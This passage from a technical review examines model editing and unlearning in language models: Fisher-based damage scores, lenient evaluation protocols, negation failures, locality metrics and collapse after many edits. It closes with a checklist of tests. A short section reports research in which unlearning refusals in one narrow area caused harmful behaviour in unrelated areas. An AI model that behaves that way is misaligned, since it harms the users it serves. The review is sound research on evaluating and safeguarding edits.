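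The shop example shows how this could happen. Raising the lamp's catalogue price p by 20 or its correction c by 10 brings its shelf price from 100 to 110, and a customer can't tell which one the shop changed. But if the shop later resets all its corrections to zero, the shelf price goes back to 100 if the shop had changed c and stays at 110 if it had changed p. Training on new data could undo an edit in the same way if the edit only offsets old information that is still stored elsewhere in the model.

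The two planting experiments also differ in what else the planted weights store. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole model on the authors to retain, so the weights they later used for planting already helped store information about those authors. Changing the planted weights could therefore damage the retained knowledge as much as changing random ones. In LACUNA, a random choice of weights would include some that store information about the people to retain, whereas the oracle choice includes none of those weights. Knowing the right location should help more in LACUNA. Real models, in which memories share neurons, are probably closer to Lee and colleagues' version.

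Location may make no difference to relearning either. The oracle's unlearning may have lasted instead because of its loss or its small number of weights. A direct test would unlearn the same planted facts with the same loss, once in the true weights and once in an equal number of random ones, and then retrain both models. Lee and colleagues had both sets of weights but report no retraining. Boglioni and colleagues retrained their models without having a random set for comparison.

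## Whether following the scores makes an edit safe

Scores that don't show where knowledge is stored might still prevent damage. An edit is safe if it does what was asked and changes nothing else that matters. An editor who follows Fisher information treats a low predicted KL divergence, ½uᵀFu, as evidence of safety. This number doesn't measure whether the edit works, and it is reliable only for small changes. It is also an average. If the average over 1,000 yes-or-no questions is 0.001, a single question could account for all of it with a divergence of 1, which is about what results when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.24.

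### A fact missing from the reference set

The scores predict an edit's side effects only on the prompts in the reference set. For example, the earlier model answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1. An editor wants to raise the logit of the target input, (2, 1), from 0 to 1, and the reference set contains only the input (2, 0). As before, raising weight 2 by 1 does this with no predicted side effects.

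Suppose the model also stores a third fact, with the input (0, 1), that is not in the reference set. The edit raises its logit from −1 to 0, so the probability of "yes" goes from 0.27 to 0.5. The KL divergence for this fact is 0.11, which the prediction did not account for. The table compares this edit with three others that raise the target's logit by the same amount.

| Edit | Change to the weights | KL on the listed fact | KL on the unlisted fact |
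|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.111 |
| Weight 1 only | (0.5, 0) | 0.083 | 0 |
| Smallest change, no scores | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| Fisher penalty with both facts listed | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.023 | 0.026 |

The edit predicted to do no damage does the most in total, almost twice as much as the smallest change. Weight 2 scored zero only because the reference set left out the fact that depends on it. When the set includes both facts, the editor finds a better compromise and learns that any change to these two weights does some damage.

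### Exam questions and encyclopedia text

Real reference sets also protect abilities they don't cover, because many weights are used for many kinds of text. FisherEdit computes its scores from 1,000 MMLU questions, but they seem to help with much more than exams. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits with FisherEdit, results on code, instruction following and four other tests stayed stable, while AlphaEdit lowered results on code and graduate-level science questions. With FisherEdit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000.

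Protection is probably weakest for abilities that exam questions and encyclopedia articles rarely exercise, such as refusing a request, admitting ignorance, or resisting a user who insists on something false. AlphaEdit and CrispEdit both take their reference data from Wikipedia. Rare knowledge is also at risk, since a few thousand samples can cover only a little of what a large model knows.

The choice of data is only part of the explanation. Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and, separately, with CrispEdit, using Wikipedia text for both methods. The model's instruction-following score fell from 69.3 to 32.9 percent with AlphaEdit but only to 67.5 percent with CrispEdit.

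MMLU can also miss damage when researchers use it to check an edited model. In the same study, fine-tuning on ZsRE questions in sequence lowered MMLU accuracy only from 69.5 to 68.8 percent, but it lowered the score on maths problems from 73.5 to 6.5 percent and the score for following instructions from 69.3 to 19.4. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that even the worst editing method it tested scored only 1.17 percent below the unedited model on questions taken from MMLU. Questions written to detect side effects showed clear differences between the methods. Someone who uses MMLU both to compute the scores and to check the result could therefore miss serious damage at both steps.

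### Choosing an answer and writing one

A lenient test can make an edit look more successful than it is. Yang and colleagues report an efficacy of 99.79 percent for AlphaEdit on CounterFact. On the same model and data set, Ikram and colleagues report 74.9 percent when the prompt includes an instruction and 50.5 percent when it doesn't. The first figure is for about 1,000 edits and the other two are for 3,000, but the tests also differ.

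Yang and colleagues only compare the new answer's probability with the old one's, while Ikram and colleagues grade the text the model generates. Suppose that after an edit meant to change the answer from Seattle to Paris, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.02, Seattle 0.01 and Vancouver 0.9. The edit passes Yang and colleagues' test because Paris is now more probable than Seattle, but the model would output "Vancouver".

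*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such differences matter. It tests six editors by using them to correct models' wrong answers to questions, one at a time. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the editors succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases on average, whereas published results are typically around 96 percent.

Many of those published results rely on teacher forcing, where the test gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it predicts the next one. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. A stricter protocol, which Ikram and colleagues call WILD, differs in four ways. The table shows results as these differences are introduced one after another, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in an added memory.

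| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a language model grade the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

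The last step causes the largest drop for all four editors. One model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered April 1st, then falsely added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that cuts the output short would count both answers as correct. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the model states the edited fact, then retracts it and gives its original answer.

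The *Mirage* experiments didn't include AlphaEdit or any editor based on Fisher information. CrispEdit has since reached about 80 percent under the same protocol with an instruction in the prompt, which shows that low scores aren't inevitable. But if an editor's published success rates come only from comparing two answers, they don't show that its edits work in practice.

### When the edited sentence says "not"

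An edit can also make a model give the new answer where it doesn't belong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, taught Llama-3-8B new facts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then prompted it with the same sentences using "is not" in place of "is". After 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer for 95.6 percent of the ordinary prompts and 73.1 percent of the negated ones. When they edited in the negated sentences instead, the model still completed 83.0 percent of the ordinary prompts with the answer that the edit had negated.

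Qwen2.5-7B was also tested on whether it could judge the edited statements as true or false. After editing with AlphaEdit, it usually failed to identify them as true, even when it could produce the edited information. It judged only 31.2 percent of the statements correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, although AlphaEdit's success rate on the ordinary prompts was 86.0 percent.

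Liu and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that all nine editors they tested collapse on all four data sets. On one data set, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of the negated prompts, compared with 65 to 78 percent of the ordinary ones. The main results also lack a comparison with the unedited model, which may handle negation badly too.

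Much of the problem arises because these editors place the change at the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and the edited matrix adds the same output there both times. Only processing at later tokens can take the "not" into account. Choosing different weights in that matrix can't separate the two prompts at the name, whatever score the editor uses.

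### Locality scores that barely move

The usual specificity test also compares only two answers, so it misses any drift toward a third. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage it overlooks. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in one batch and varied λ, the strength of MEMIT's penalty on changes to preserved outputs. They compared the usual score with two direct measures of change on unrelated questions: the KL divergence and how often the most likely next token stayed the same.

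| λ | Usual specificity score | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (default) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

The usual score moves by 2.6 points over a 10,000-fold change in λ. At the default setting, it is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's score, although the top token has changed for almost a quarter of the unrelated questions. Some of those changes must be harmless, since a model can start the same answer with a different word. The KL divergence also counts harmless changes, so both measure how much the outputs changed, not how much worse they became.

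On ZsRE, the usual score misleadingly rose from 38.5 percent before editing to 43.4 percent at the default λ, even though the top token stayed the same for only 43.6 percent of questions. One reason is that the unedited model gave answers consistent with the data set for only about a third of the test questions, so it had no correct knowledge to preserve for the rest.

These measures also change how editing methods compare. AlphaEdit and MEMIT have nearly equal specificity on CounterFact by the usual score (87.2 and 87.7 percent), but AlphaEdit changes unrelated outputs more when the change is measured by KL divergence (0.63 against 0.43).

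### Predicted cost and measured damage

The same experiment partly tests whether predicted damage tracks real damage. MEMIT's penalty is one such prediction, and the five settings fall in the same order whether ranked by the size of the penalty or by KL divergence. But the two did not grow in proportion. Between the two strongest settings, the penalty term in layer 6 grew more than 30-fold, while the KL divergence grew about eightfold.

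MEMIT's penalty uses activations rather than Fisher information, and five settings of one method are a small sample. But in Xiao and colleagues' K-FAC results, described earlier, the estimate and the measured divergence also rose and fell together on different scales. Predicted damage therefore seems useful for choosing between settings of one editor, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a particular edit's damage is acceptable.

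A stronger test would predict the damage from each of many separate edits and compare it with the measured KL divergence, on the reference prompts and on other kinds of prompts. The difference between the results on the two groups would show how much damage the reference prompts don't capture.

### Collapse after a few edits

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few edits with early methods can make a large language model collapse. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the general abilities of Llama-2-7B as edits accumulated. Most methods preserved them for fewer than 20 edits, and a few for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models returned empty text or random characters for any input.

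The editor based on knowledge neurons did worst in that comparison, with a drastic loss of ability in fewer than ten edits. It also uses an attribution score most directly to choose what to change. Choosing high-attribution neurons clearly didn't make the edits safe, though the score may not have caused the damage, since the editor also writes its changes in an unusual way.

Later editing methods corrected an inconsistency in how ROME computed its keys, limited the size of each update and protected earlier edits. Protecting earlier edits seems to matter a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' comparison for *FisherEdit*, MEMIT, apparently in its original form, had an efficacy of 48.0 percent after about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. For the negation experiments, Liu and colleagues added the keys of past edits to MEMIT's preserved set, which required no scores for individual weights. MEMIT then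 reached 98.2 percent after 2,000 edits, on a stricter test that required an exact match.

Collapse has become rarer at these numbers of edits, but it hasn't disappeared. AlphaEdit still broke down by 5,000 edits in the reproduction study discussed earlier. *Mirage* reports an average success rate of about 9 percent across methods and models for 1,000 edits made one at a time, with ROME and MEMIT scoring almost zero. MEMIT did best when all the edits were in a single batch. In a smaller test with five batches of 20, edits in the first batch initially worked well but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

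### Honesty, refusals and trust in false evidence

There is weak evidence that factual edits affect safety-related behaviour. Li and colleagues report that a few dozen edits compromised safety "to a certain extent", though they call the loss significant in their abstract. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies text as toxic or not. Neither benchmark tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

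Such scores can also stay high when a model is broken. In Ikram and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT reduced Llama-3-8B's scores on maths and on following instructions to zero, yet its TruthfulQA score rose from 50.7 to 51.3. Using AlphaEdit to insert 3,000 false facts from CounterFact lowered the TruthfulQA score to 41.5, but it also damaged every other ability they measured. The loss of truthfulness may be part of that general damage, or may come from learning so many falsehoods.

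*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests a model on passages that either agree with its prior knowledge or contradict it. The contradicting passages present the same alternative answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or with unsupported authority. In a pilot with 1,000 edits, the model accepted false claims more often. Its responses also varied much less from fact to fact (the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56), so it was losing the ability to treat facts differently according to its prior knowledge. An accuracy test would not reveal this loss. The edits used LoRA, so the result may not carry over to editors that change a few matrices directly.

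The effects of edits aimed at behaviour can spread too. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found, in two models of about 7 billion weights, that unlearning refusals in one narrow area could cause harmful behaviour in unrelated ones. Including a small amount of data from the affected areas during unlearning largely restored good behaviour, much as listing the missing fact reduced the damage in the three-fact example. But the developer first has to discover which areas are affected.

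### Checks to run besides the score

Low predicted damage can help an editor decide which edit to try first, but the editor should still test the edited model before using it.

| Check | Failure that it could catch |
|---|---|
| Compare output probabilities before and after the edit on prompts unlike the reference set, including the worst cases | An unlisted fact changes although the predicted cost is zero |
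| Let the model answer until it stops, with and without an instruction | A right answer followed by repetition, errors or a retraction |
| Ask negated and true-or-false versions of the edited fact | The new answer appears after "is not" |
| Test maths and instruction following as well as MMLU | MMLU hardly changes while other abilities collapse |
| Test refusals, honesty and responses to false passages directly | Safety-related behaviour changes without a loss of accuracy |
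| Retest the earliest edits after every batch | Later edits overwrite earlier ones |
| After unlearning, retrain a copy of the model and test it again | Information that seemed to be gone returns |
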